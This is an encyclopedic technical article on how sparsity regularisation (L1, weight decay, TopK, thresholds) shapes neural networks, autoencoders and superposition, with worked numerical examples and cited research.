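# How sparsity regularisation shapes the internal structure of neural networks

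## Wide networks, autoencoders and the kinds of sparsity

Sparsity regularisation is a family of techniques that push some of the numbers inside a neural network to zero during training. Engineers use it to make networks smaller and reduce the computation they need, and researchers use it to make them easier to interpret. It also changes a network's internal organisation. A layer with thousands of neurons can end up passing its information through a few active neurons, a few directions or a few connections, so that it works much like a far narrower layer.

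### Networks, training and penalties

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another, with each number in the new list coming from one neuron. The neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. A whole layer then computes h = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W is a table of weights with one row for each neuron, b holds the biases, and h holds the neurons' outputs, or activations. A layer's width is the number of neurons in it. Layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers.

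Training sets the weights. A loss function measures how far the network's output lies from the desired one, and the training loss is the average over all training examples. An algorithm such as stochastic gradient descent works out, from a few examples at a time, how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Regularisation adds a second term, so that training minimises

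training loss + λ × penalty,

where the number λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty can fall on the weights or on the activations. An L0 penalty counts the non-zero entries of a list, an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. For the list (3, 0, −4) the three come to 2, 7 and 25. An L2 penalty on the weights goes by the name of weight decay.

Penalties matter most when a network has more parameters than its task needs. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) describes a common strategy of training such a network and compressing it afterwards, partly because such networks seem easier to train. It cites work that predicted 95% of a network's parameters from the remaining 5%. In a network like that, many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, so even a small penalty can determine which one training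 reaches.

### The narrow code of an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) describe an encoder that turns the input x into a code h = f(x) and a decoder that turns the code into a reconstruction g(h). Training minimises the reconstruction error, for instance the squared distance between x and g(f(x)), summed over the examples. A network that simply copied its input would have zero error but learn nothing useful, so the architecture or the training objective has to prevent copying.

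Autoencoders originally used a code with fewer numbers than the input. Suppose every training example is a pair of the form (t, 2t). A code of one number is enough, because the encoder can keep t and the decoder can return (t, 2t). An input off that line, such as (1, 0), comes back as (1, 2). The autoencoder therefore reconstructs inputs that fit the pattern of its training data and fails on others, as intended. When the encoder and decoder are linear and training minimises squared error, the code captures the same subspace as principal component analysis, the standard statistical method for finding the few directions along which data vary most.

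An overcomplete code, which has more numbers than the input, removes this protection because the autoencoder can copy the input. A sparsity penalty can restore it, because a wide code that must stay mostly zero also cannot reconstruct every possible input well.

### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the colour red, a left-facing curve and a dog's snout as examples from image recognition. They found it hard to define a feature exactly, so they used a slightly circular definition, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They hypothesise that features correspond to directions in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron in a layer. Under this hypothesis, the layer's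 activations are the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a layer of two neurons, whose activations form the horizontal and vertical axes of a plane. Each feature is an arrow in that plane. If the arrow for "red" points along the horizontal axis and the arrow for "curved" along the vertical one, each neuron responds to a single feature, so both are monosemantic. Rotating the two arrows by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, so both become polysemantic, but the arrows are still perpendicular, and rotating them back recovers everything. If five arrows are arranged in the plane like the spokes of a wheel, they can't all be perpendicular to each other, so a reading along one picks up part of the others. This is superposition,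 the representation of more features than there are dimensions. Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but the rotated pair shows that neurons can also be polysemantic without it.

Superposition causes few errors when features are rarely present. For example, a single neuron's activation could be the strength of one feature minus the strength of another, where each strength is 0 or 1. A positive activation then indicates the first feature, and a negative activation indicates the second. This fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens in one input in 400 if each occurs independently in 5% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time,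 the networks represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

### Four kinds of sparsity in one layer

In those experiments the data were sparse. A network can itself be sparse in several ways, and a layer of four ReLU neurons with four inputs and no biases is large enough to show them. Its weight matrix W has 16 entries. The table below gives four versions of W and the activations each produces for the inputs (1, 2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2, 1).

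| Kind of sparsity | Weights | Activations for (1, 2, 3, 4) | Activations for (4, 3, 2, 1) | Zero weights | Independent directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 on the diagonal, −1 elsewhere | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Neuron | rows (1, 2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1, 1), then two rows of zeros | (12, 11, 0, 0) | (13, 14, 0, 0) | 8 | 2 |
| Weight | 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (4, 3, 2, 1) | 12 | 4 |
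| Rank | rows of 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s | (10, 20, 30, 40) | (10, 20, 30, 40) | 0 | 1 |

Under activation sparsity, each of the two inputs activates a different single neuron, and each of the four neurons is active for some input. Under neuron sparsity, the last two neurons are inactive for every input, so deleting them would change nothing. Weight sparsity leaves each neuron with a single connection, yet all four neurons are active. Rank sparsity is the hardest to spot because every weight is non-zero and every neuron is active. But each activation is a multiple of the sum of the input's entries, so the layer transmits only one number and the two inputs become indistinguishable.

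Hoefler and colleagues similarly distinguish deleting a neuron, which removes a whole row or column from a weight matrix, from deleting a connection, which removes one entry. They discuss zeros that change with each example under a separate heading. They do not count splitting a matrix into smaller factors, the usual way to exploit low rank, as sparsification. "Rank sparsity" therefore uses the word a little loosely, but the effect belongs with the others because it also leaves a wide layer computing only what a narrower one could.

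Neuron sparsity also produces zero activations, zero weights and a lower rank, but none of these implies neuron sparsity. A count of zero activations can therefore mislead. *BitSparse* (2026) measured about 93% zeros in the feed-forward layers of Nemotron-H, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In a much smaller model, the share rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%. The Nemotron-H average would be the same if a fixed 7% of neurons were active for every input and the rest were dead. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), which trained language models with L1 regularisation, examined dead neurons separately. Its models averaged fewer than 30 non-zero activations across their layers. The number varied with the text and was often lowest on fragments of web addresses such as "doi" and "gov", where the next piece of text is easy to predict.

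### Width, dimension and information

Researchers use "bottleneck" for a limit on any of three quantities. A narrow autoencoder limits width, the number of neurons. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the word this way for a toy model whose hidden space is smaller than its input, and in that model width and dimension are equal. They differ in the rank-sparse layer of the table, which is four neurons wide but transmits only one dimension, so counting its neurons would not reveal the bottleneck.

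A limit on information restricts how many different inputs remain distinguishable after the layer, and neither width nor dimension determines that number. A single activation with unlimited decimal places could hold the text of a library in its digits. Shi and colleagues show that if each of m activations lies between −R and R, and two values count as different only when they are at least δ apart, the layer can carry at most m × log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits. With R = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 7.7 bits per neuron, and the limit grows without bound as δ approaches zero. A very wide layer may still carry little information if only a few of its neurons can be active at once.

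### Why L1 gives exact zeros

Suppose that the data alone would set some weight or activation to the value x, and that a penalty pulls it towards zero. With an L1 penalty of strength 0.5, training settles on the value a that minimises

(a − x)²/2 + 0.5|a|.

For positive a, the slope of this expression is a − x + 0.5, which is zero at a = x − 0.5. If x = 2, the minimum is at a = 1.5. If x = 0.3, the formula gives a = −0.2, which contradicts the assumption that a is positive. In this case, the slope is positive for every positive a and, by a similar check, negative for every negative a, so the minimum is at exactly a = 0.

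Unlike an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty gives a = 0 only when x = 0. Replacing 0.5|a| with 0.5a²/2 changes the slope to 1.5a − x, which is zero at a = x/1.5. Then x = 2 gives a ≈ 1.33, and x = 0.3 gives a = 0.2.

Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, explain the difference between the L1 and L2 penalties in terms of forces. The L1 penalty pulls a value *a* towards zero with constant strength λ, however small *a* becomes, while the L2 penalty pulls with strength λ|*a*|, which fades as *a* approaches zero. They compare L1 to a weight hanging from a spring, with the weight's height above the ground representing the value. A heavy enough weight sinks to the ground and stays there. L2 is like a second spring in place of the weight, and the two springs balance above the ground however stiff the second one is.

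In general, L1 sets every value between −λ and λ to zero and moves every other value closer to zero by λ, a rule that *Sparse Modeling in Quantum Many-Body Problems* (2019) writes out as the soft threshold function. So L1 also shrinks the values it keeps. In the example, 2 became 1.5 although nothing in the data pointed to 1.5. An L0 penalty of 0.5 on any non-zero value would have removed the 0.3 and left the 2 intact. But *Classic machine learning methods* (2023) points out that L0 is neither differentiable nor convex, which makes it awkward to minimise. L1 is the usual convex substitute, despite the shrinkage it causes.

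The one-variable calculation applies exactly only when the variables do not interact. Mairal, Bach and Ponce note that when they do, a larger λ generally produces more zeros but occasionally produces fewer.

### Rotation and the choice of individual neurons

The same difference is visible in a plot of the pairs of numbers whose penalty stays within a fixed limit. With an L2 penalty, these pairs fill a disc. With an L1 penalty, they fill a diamond with its corners on the axes, and the best pair often lies at a corner, where one number is zero. Robert Tibshirani wrote in 1996 that with the disc "there are no corners for the contours to hit", in a passage that *Geometry of Sparsity-Inducing Norms* (2025) reproduces.

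Rotating a vector leaves its L2 penalty unchanged but can change its L1 penalty. The vector (1, 0) has a penalty of 1 under both. Rotating it by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71) keeps the L2 penalty at 1 but raises the L1 penalty to 1.41. In the picture of the two arrows, an L2 penalty on the activations therefore cannot distinguish the monosemantic layer from its rotated, polysemantic counterpart, while an L1 penalty favours the monosemantic layer whenever one feature is present alone. Across a dataset, L1 favours one neuron per feature when features seldom occur together. If both features are present at strength 1, the monosemantic activations (1, 1) have an L1 penalty of 2, while the rotated ones, (0, 1.41), have a penalty of only 1.41.

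Elhage and colleagues call a layer's axes privileged when something about the network makes them different from other directions. ReLU already makes them different because it acts on each neuron separately. An L1 penalty on the activations adds another reason for features to line up with neurons.

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, measured how much this can matter in logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no predictions. Ng trained it on 100 examples with up to 1,000 input variables, only one of which was relevant. As irrelevant variables were added, the error stayed low with an L1 penalty but rapidly approached 50%, no better than guessing, with an L2 penalty. Ng also proved that the number of examples needed with L1 grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant variables, whereas for any method whose predictions don't change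 when the inputs are rotated, it grows at least proportionally in the worst case. The experiment suited L1 because the relevant information lay along a single input axis. If Ng had rotated the data first, L2 would have done just as well as before, but there would have been no sparse solution for L1 to find.

Weight decay, an L2 penalty, can switch off whole neurons when it acts on two successive layers of weights, although one might expect L1 to produce sparse networks and L2 to leave them dense. This happens because penalising the two layers together implicitly applies a penalty of a different form. A penalty's effect depends on its formula, where in the network it acts, and the data.

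## How sparse activity limits the information in a wide layer

An autoencoder with an overcomplete code can reach zero reconstruction error without learning anything about its data. Larochelle (2012) raises the possibility, in the lecture slides *Autoencoders*, that each hidden unit could simply copy a different input. Suppose the inputs are images of 100 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and the code has 1,000 ReLU units. The first 100 units can each copy one pixel, and the decoder can copy those values to the output with zero weights on the other 900 units. This network reconstructs random noise as accurately as photographs.

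*Sparse autoencoder* (Ng, 2011) describes two ways to stop an autoencoder from just copying its input. The hidden layer can be narrow, such as 50 units for 100 pixels, or it can be wide, with units that are inactive most of the time. If at most 10 of 1,000 units can be active, copying each pixel to its own unit works only for images with 10 or fewer non-black pixels. For any other image, the network needs units that each represent a pattern of several pixels.

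### Counting the possible codes

The limit is easiest to calculate for units that are either on or off. A layer of 1,000 such units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible codes, so it can carry 1,000 bits. If exactly 10 units must be on, the number of codes falls to

C(1000, 10) = 1000! / (10! × 990!) ≈ 2.6 × 10²³,

and the layer can carry log₂ of that number, about 78 bits. An unrestricted layer of 78 on-off units could carry as much. The wide layer therefore has the information limit of a much narrower one, although each of its 1,000 units can still be on for some inputs.

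With 100 active units, the limit is 464 bits, and with 500 it is 995, almost the same as with no restriction. Widening the layer to 10,000 units also raises the limit, from 78 bits to 111 for 10 active units. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, an infinitely wide autoencoder that activates one unit at a time. It can reconstruct every input perfectly by giving each its own unit, but it then learns no structure in the data.

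### Magnitudes and precision

Most codes also carry information in how strongly each unit is active. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, put an upper bound on the total of

k × (B + log₂ m) bits,

where k of the m units are active, log₂ m bits identify each active unit and B bits give its magnitude. With 10 of 1,000 units active and 128 distinguishable magnitudes (B = 7), the bound is 170 bits. The exact figure is 78 + 70 = 148, because the bound also pays for the order in which the active units are listed, and the order carries no information. A dense layer of 1,000 units with the same precision could carry 7,000 bits.

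Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the formula to a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, an early language model. With 65 of 25,000 units active, the code takes 1,405 bits per token (a word or part of a word), against 5,376 bits for the 768 original activations at the same precision. The comparison slightly favours the sparse code, which captures only 93% of the variance. They also considered a code with a separate unit for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one unit is ever active. They give its length as 13,993 bits. Their own formula gives about 2,006, but even by that figure this code is longer than the autoencoder's, despite being sparser.

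Codes with equal reconstruction error can also differ in their features, as Ayonrinde and colleagues found on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The widest and sparsest code had units that resembled whole digits from the dataset, while the densest had units for small fragments. The code that gave the shortest description was between these two, and its units resembled pen strokes. Makhzani and Frey had seen part of this pattern in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), where the strokes grew longer as they reduced the number of active units from 100 to 40.

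Like the limit for a dense layer, these bit counts assume finite precision. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) gives the number of bits needed to encode a value x rounded to steps of size δ. If p is the probability density of x, the rounded value has a probability of about p(x)δ and takes −log₂ p(x) − log₂ δ bits to encode. Each halving of δ therefore adds one bit per active unit.

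The tolerable error can determine how precisely each active value needs to be recorded. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) count ½ log₂(variance / tolerated squared error) bits for each active value, or 3.3 bits if the tolerated error is 1% of the variance and 6.6 bits if it is 0.01%. To choose a tolerance, they rounded the activations of the vision model DINOv3 more and more coarsely. Image classification and segmentation barely got worse until the rounded activations explained less than about 80% of the variance, whereas depth estimation required about 90%.

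Without noise or rounding, even one active unit can be enough to memorise a dataset. An encoder could give the first of a million training images the value 0.000001, the second 0.000002 and so on, and a sufficiently complex decoder could return the right image for each. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, warn of this kind of overfitting. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic doesn't prevent it, since numbering a million images takes only 20 bits. Adding noise of size 0.01 to the unit would prevent it by making neighbouring values indistinguishable. A linear decoder would also prevent it, because a single active unit could then only move the reconstruction along a line.

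### Why a limited code helps learning

In *Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks*, Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun (2007) explain that sparsity helps by limiting the information in the code. They define the energy of an input as the lowest reconstruction error that any code can achieve for it. Training lowers the energy of the training examples, but unless something keeps the energy of other inputs high, it can fall everywhere, as it does in a network that copies its input. Probabilistic models keep it high by adding a term that involves all possible inputs, but this term is usually very hard to compute.

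Ranzato and colleagues replace that term with a restriction on the code. If the code can take only N different values, the decoder can produce at most N different outputs, so at most N inputs can have zero error. Training moves these outputs close to the training examples, which leaves most other inputs with a higher error. In the example of 10 active on-off units, N is 2.6 × 10²³, while there are nearly 10²⁴¹ possible 100-pixel images with 256 levels of brightness. The network therefore can't learn to copy every possible image, but it could still memorise the training set, because N is far larger than any training set.

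They compared three kinds of 200-unit code, trained on 20,000 MNIST digits: their own sparse autoencoder, principal component analysis (PCA), and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic model with noisy on-off units. They rounded each unit to one of 5 or 256 levels, reconstructed the digits from the rounded codes, and estimated the number of bits from how often each level occurred. PCA had the lowest error with 256 levels and the highest with 5. The Boltzmann machine tolerated coarse rounding well, as expected from a model trained with noise. The sparse autoencoder seemed to offer the best trade-off between error and bits.

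They then trained a linear classifier to recognise digits from each code. The sparse autoencoder gave the best results, at a setting that used fewer bits but had more reconstruction error. The method with the lowest reconstruction error did not classify best. The experiment supports their argument, but the bit estimate can overstate the information in a code because it treats the units as independent and pools them into one distribution. This probably puts PCA at a disadvantage, because its components differ widely in variance.

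### Four ways to limit activity

The L1 approach trains the autoencoder to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|,

where x̂ is the reconstruction and zⱼ is the activation of code unit j. The strength λ controls the number of active units only indirectly, so it needs tuning. L1 also shrinks the values it keeps, and Gao and colleagues measured this in trained autoencoders. They held the decoder and the choice of active units fixed and searched for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. In autoencoders trained with L1 the activations rose on average, so the penalty had made them too small.

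A target firing rate instead constrains each unit's average activation over the training examples, ρ̂ⱼ, to be close to a small number ρ. Lecture slides by Razvan Bunescu use ρ = 0.05. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities:

Σⱼ [ρ log(ρ/ρ̂ⱼ) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ⱼ))].

The penalty is zero when every unit's average activation equals ρ, and it grows without limit as any average approaches zero, which discourages dead units. But Makhzani and Frey point out that it does not guarantee a sparse code for each input. If ρ is 0.05, for example, all 1,000 units in a layer could meet the target by being fully active for the same 5% of inputs and inactive for the rest.

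Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues (2006), in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, built a similar constraint into the activation function. For training example t, unit j has the output

z̄ⱼ(t) = η exp(βzⱼ(t)) / ζⱼ(t), where ζⱼ(t) = η exp(βzⱼ(t)) + (1 − η) ζⱼ(t − 1).

The running sum ζⱼ acts as a threshold that rises when the unit has recently had large inputs, so the unit responds strongly only to an unusually large input. The parameter η sets how quickly earlier examples lose their influence on the sum, and β sets how close the output is to binary. After training, the threshold stays fixed.

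With 200 units and image patches of 12 × 12 pixels, the method learned detectors for edges at particular places and angles, and on MNIST it learned pen strokes. Ordinary training of the encoder failed because the function was too flat for most inputs, so the researchers alternated between finding the best code for each example and adjusting the weights. They also had to let some units stay active all the time to represent the average brightness of a patch.

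TopK, the rule in Makhzani and Frey's *k*-sparse autoencoder, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active units directly, so no L1 penalty is needed. However, training adjusts only the units that TopK selects, so units that are not selected early on may never become active. Makhzani and Frey therefore began with k = 100 and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training. In much wider autoencoders, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of units were dead without preventive measures. They reduced this to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million units by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead units to reconstruct what the active ones miss. TopK also uses k units for every input regardless of its complexity, which Gao and colleagues consider probably suboptimal.

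A learned threshold lets the number of active units vary. The JumpReLU function leaves an activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. Because the output jumps at θ, the ordinary gradient can't be used to adjust the threshold, and training has to use an approximation. The threshold needs to be combined with a sparsity penalty or target, because training could otherwise lower θ or enlarge the activations until every unit exceeds the threshold.

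The table applies three of these rules to two sets of activations. The L1 row uses the soft threshold, which is the exact solution when units do not interact. The squared error in the L1 formula above is not halved, so the threshold is λ/2, and λ = 1 subtracts 0.5.

| Rule | Result for (2.0, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1) | Result for (0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 with λ = 1 | (1.5, 0.4, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) |
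| TopK with k = 2 | (2.0, 0.9, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) |
| Threshold at 0.5 | (2.0, 0.9, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0, 0) |

A target firing rate has no row because its effect depends on the unit's activations for other inputs.

### Small values and large decoders

An autoencoder can lower an L1 penalty without making its code sparser. Suppose an active unit has the value 2 and its decoder direction is (3, 4), so it contributes (6, 8) to the reconstruction. Changing the value to 0.002 and the direction to (3000, 4000) leaves the contribution the same but divides the unit's penalty by 1,000. Lu and colleagues show that this rescaling defeats any smooth penalty with its minimum at zero, and that the same trick generally works with deeper decoders. According to Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun, the activations become tiny while some decoder directions grow without bound and others collapse to zero. Training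 then fails even though the loss keeps falling.

A common solution is to fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. In the example, the direction becomes (0.6, 0.8), and the unit must take the value 10 to contribute (6, 8). *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies a 512-unit sparse autoencoder to a 128-unit layer of a physics network, uses this constraint so that a larger activation always means the direction is more strongly present. Weight decay on the decoder also works, because it penalises large decoder weights. Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun objected that rescaling the directions during training makes it less clear what the training minimises. They instead made the encoder and decoder share weights, so enlarging a decoder direction also enlarges the activation and worsens the reconstruction. TopK doesn't require any of these measures, because rescaling doesn't change how many units are non-zero.

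The loophole depends on activations that are small but still informative. Rippel (2013), in *On representation and sparsity*, argues that such activations are not sparse. Rippel's example is an autoencoder with several layers of sigmoid units, whose outputs never reach zero. A penalty may push a unit's values down to 0.001 and 0.002, but a complex decoder can distinguish these as well as 0.1 and 0.2. On Rippel's account, a unit is inactive only if small changes in its value leave the reconstruction the same. A unit that always had the value π would be as uninformative as one that was always zero. ReLU helps because it maps a range of inputs to exactly the same output.

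If the decoder is linear, fixing the lengths of the directions largely answers Rippel's objection, because a change of 0.001 in one unit then moves the reconstruction by only 0.001. In a deeper decoder, later layers can amplify that change, but noise of a fixed size well above 0.001 would hide it in either case.

### One narrow code or many small ones

A narrow layer and a sparse wide layer can have the same information limit but suit different data. Suppose every data point lies on one of the three axes of a three-dimensional space. A narrow linear autoencoder and a sparse one both need three code units to reconstruct all the points, but the sparse one needs only one active unit for each point. If the decoder is linear, all reconstructions that use the same k units lie on one k-dimensional plane. A narrow layer of 10 units has one such plane, while a layer of 1,000 units with 10 active has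 one for each of the 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of active units. The reconstructions are restricted to these planes even if the activations have unlimited precision.

Lu and colleagues distinguish adaptive sparsity, where a layer uses different units for different inputs, from fixed sparsity, where it uses the same few units for every input. Fixed sparsity tends to arise in a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder produces a mean and a noise level for each unit. Training fills unneeded units with pure noise, which the decoder has to keep out of the reconstruction. A linear decoder can do this only by giving those units zero weights, which removes them for all inputs and turns the wide layer into a narrow one.

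Lu and colleagues' alternative, VAEase, multiplies each unit by one minus its noise level before decoding. A unit full of noise has a noise level near 1, so the decoder receives a value near zero, and the same unit can still be active for another input. They studied data that lie on several low-dimensional pieces and proved that, as the decoder's noise parameter approaches zero, the best VAEase solution reconstructs the data arbitrarily well and almost always uses as many active units on each piece as that piece has dimensions. The proof assumes that the code has at least as many units as the pieces have dimensions in total. It does not guarantee that training finds this solution, so they also tested the method on artificial data with known dimensions. The table compares the true dimension of each piece with the number of active units that each method used there.

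| Piece of the data | True dimension | L1 | TopK | VAE | VAEase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, first | 4 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Flat, second | 4 | 11 | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| Flat, third | 4 | 8 | 7 | 13 | 4 |
| Curved, first | 5 | 20 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Curved, second | 5 | 26 | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Curved, third | 10 | 39 | 18 | 20 | 11 |
| Curved, fourth | 10 | 29 | 19 | 19 | 11 |

On the flat pieces, the VAE used 13 units throughout, close to the 12 dimensions of the three pieces combined. TopK had k = 4, so each input activated at most four units. Its counts were higher because Lu and colleagues averaged activations over each piece, and TopK used different units for different points on the same piece. A sparse code can therefore be adaptive and still divide the data more finely than their structure requires.

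VAEase's advantage was less consistent on real data. On pictures of clothing, it used an average of 12.4 active units compared with 15 for TopK, but had slightly higher reconstruction error. On activations from a language model, it used 22.5 compared with 30 and had lower error.

Fel and colleagues make units switch on in fixed groups, so one group can represent a piece with several dimensions. Identifying the active units also takes fewer bits. Choosing 2 of 200 groups of five units takes about 14 bits, compared with 78 for choosing any 10 of 1,000 units. In their tests on DINOv3, groups of two to four directions generally gave shorter descriptions of the activations than single directions.

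## How weight decay switches off neurons

Weight decay can switch off a neuron for every input by driving all its weights to zero, even though an L2 penalty on a single value only shrinks that value. This happens because scaling up one layer can compensate for scaling down another, which is also how an autoencoder can lower its L1 penalty without becoming sparser.

### Rescaling a neuron

A ReLU neuron with input weights w, bias b and output weights v contributes

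v × ReLU(w·x + b)

to the next layer, where v has one entry for each neuron there. ReLU is homogeneous, which means that multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. If w and b are multiplied by c and v is divided by c, the neuron's contribution therefore stays the same for every input. The weight decay cost does change. Counting half the sum of squared weights and leaving the bias unpenalised, it becomes

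(c²‖w‖² + ‖v‖²/c²)/2,

where the norm ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of w's entries.

Suppose a neuron's input weights w have norm 4 and its output weights v have norm 1. The weight decay penalty on the neuron is (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5. Multiplying w by c = 1/2 and dividing v by c makes both norms 2 and lowers the penalty to (4 + 4)/2 = 4, the lowest possible for any c. In general, the best choice is c = √(‖v‖/‖w‖), which makes the two norms equal and gives a penalty of ‖w‖ × ‖v‖, the product of the original norms.

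*PathProx* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) states the result as the neural balance theorem. If a network computes its function with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, then every homogeneous unit in it has input and output weights of equal norm. The proof is that rescaling an unbalanced unit would lower the sum without changing the function. The theorem holds for any architecture, including convolutional networks, where each channel counts as a unit. An early version of the sparsity result that follows from the theorem appeared in 1998 but became well known only after its rediscovery in 2015, according to *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (Parhi and Nowak, 2023).

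The argument works when the activation function is ReLU, leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of replacing them with zero) or linear. It fails for the sigmoid, because doubling a sigmoid's input does not double its output.

### A penalty on whole neurons

Because rebalancing is free, minimising the sum of squares gives the same functions as minimising the sum of the products ‖wₖ‖ × ‖vₖ‖ over all neurons k. Rescaling once more, so that every wₖ has norm 1, moves each neuron's whole size into its output weights. For a network with one hidden layer, training then minimises

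training loss + λ Σₖ ‖vₖ‖.

The norms are no longer squared. Statisticians call this penalty the group lasso, and it treats each neuron's output weights as one group. With a single output, ‖vₖ‖ is |vₖ|, so the penalty is L1.

The smallest case shows the change from L2 to L1 directly. Let a neuron have one input weight w and one output weight v, and suppose the data alone would set their product to 0.3. With a penalty strength of 0.5, training minimises

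(wv − 0.3)²/2 + 0.5(w² + v²)/2.

Setting both weights to zero gives a total loss of 0.045. Setting both to 0.32, so that their product is 0.1, gives 0.07, of which 0.02 is error and 0.05 is the weight decay penalty. No other choice of weights gives a loss below 0.045. An L2 penalty of the same strength on the product would have kept the product at 0.2.

When a network has several outputs, the group lasso removes or keeps each neuron as a whole, rather than removing individual weights. If the neurons do not interact and fitting the data without the penalty would give a neuron output weights z, the penalty sets them to zero when ‖z‖ is at most λ, and otherwise shortens z by λ. With λ = 1, the output weights (0.6, 0.7) become (0, 0), because their norm is 0.92. The weights (3, 0.5) become (2.01, 0.34), whereas an L1 penalty on each entry would give (2, 0).

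In a deeper network, the output weights of one hidden layer are the input weights of the next, so each internal weight belongs to two products. The balance theorem still applies to every neuron, but the added depth also pushes the middle layers towards a few dimensions.

### Neurons that serve several outputs

Two neurons with the same input weights and bias have the same activation, so a single neuron can replace them if its output weights are the sum of theirs. Suppose the shared input weights have norm 1 and the output weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron feeds a different output. The total penalty for the two neurons is 1 + 1 = 2. The merged neuron has output weights (1, 1) and a penalty of √2, or about 1.41.

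*Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) proves that if two neurons feed separate sets of outputs and their input weights are close enough, even if not identical, replacing them with one shared neuron lowers the sum of the fit error and the penalty. The output weights determine how much the penalty falls, while the increase in fit error shrinks to zero as the input weights approach each other. How close they must be depends on λ and the data.

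The same work tested this on 50 points in two dimensions, with three outputs generated by a random network of five neurons. Networks of 150 neurons were trained to fit these points for two million steps. Weight decay left 5 neurons active, all of which contributed to every output. An L1 penalty left 85, and training without a penalty left 130. The L1 result probably reflects the training more than the penalty itself. If L1 covers both layers, the rescaling argument gives a penalty of 2√(‖w‖₁‖v‖₁) per neuron, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and this favours merging neurons even more than weight decay does. But the L1 strength was only 10⁻⁹, compared with 10⁻⁶ for weight decay, because the experimenters chose the largest value at which each network still fitted the data.

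With only one output, merging neurons may not reduce the penalty. The penalty is 2 for two neurons with output weights of 1, for one merged neuron with an output weight of 2, and for twenty copies with output weights of 0.1. Weight decay therefore allows a sparse optimum here, but it doesn't rule out dense ones.

### How many neurons an optimum needs

Such ties can occur even without duplicate neurons. In a network with one input and one output, each neuron adds a kink to the graph, where the slope changes by |w| × |v|. As Parhi and Nowak explain, weight decay therefore penalises the total change in slope. Suppose the network must pass through the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The slope has to rise from 0 to 2, so the penalty is at least 2, and all three networks in the table have a penalty of exactly 2.

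| Positions of the kinks | Change in slope at each | Neurons | Weight decay cost | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2.83 |

Adding more kinks between 1 and 2 would give optimal networks with as many neurons as one likes. In the general case, according to Parhi and Nowak, for N data points and any number of inputs there is always an optimal network with one hidden layer, one output and fewer than N neurons. The optimal functions form a convex set, and these sparse networks are its corners. Averaging two of them gives another optimal function, but it may need the neurons of both. The result assumes that the biases are unpenalised and that the network has a skip connection, an unpenalised linear path from input to output.

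The last column of the table shows a penalty that breaks the tie by raising each product |w| × |v| to the power p = 1/2. In *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2025) studied this penalty for p between 0 and 1. They proved that if p is small enough, minimising the penalty among one-input networks that fit the data exactly gives one with the fewest possible neurons. How small p must be depends on the data. They proved a similar result for networks with more inputs, but it counts non-zero input weights and biases instead of neurons. Weight decay corresponds to p = 1 and has no such guarantee.

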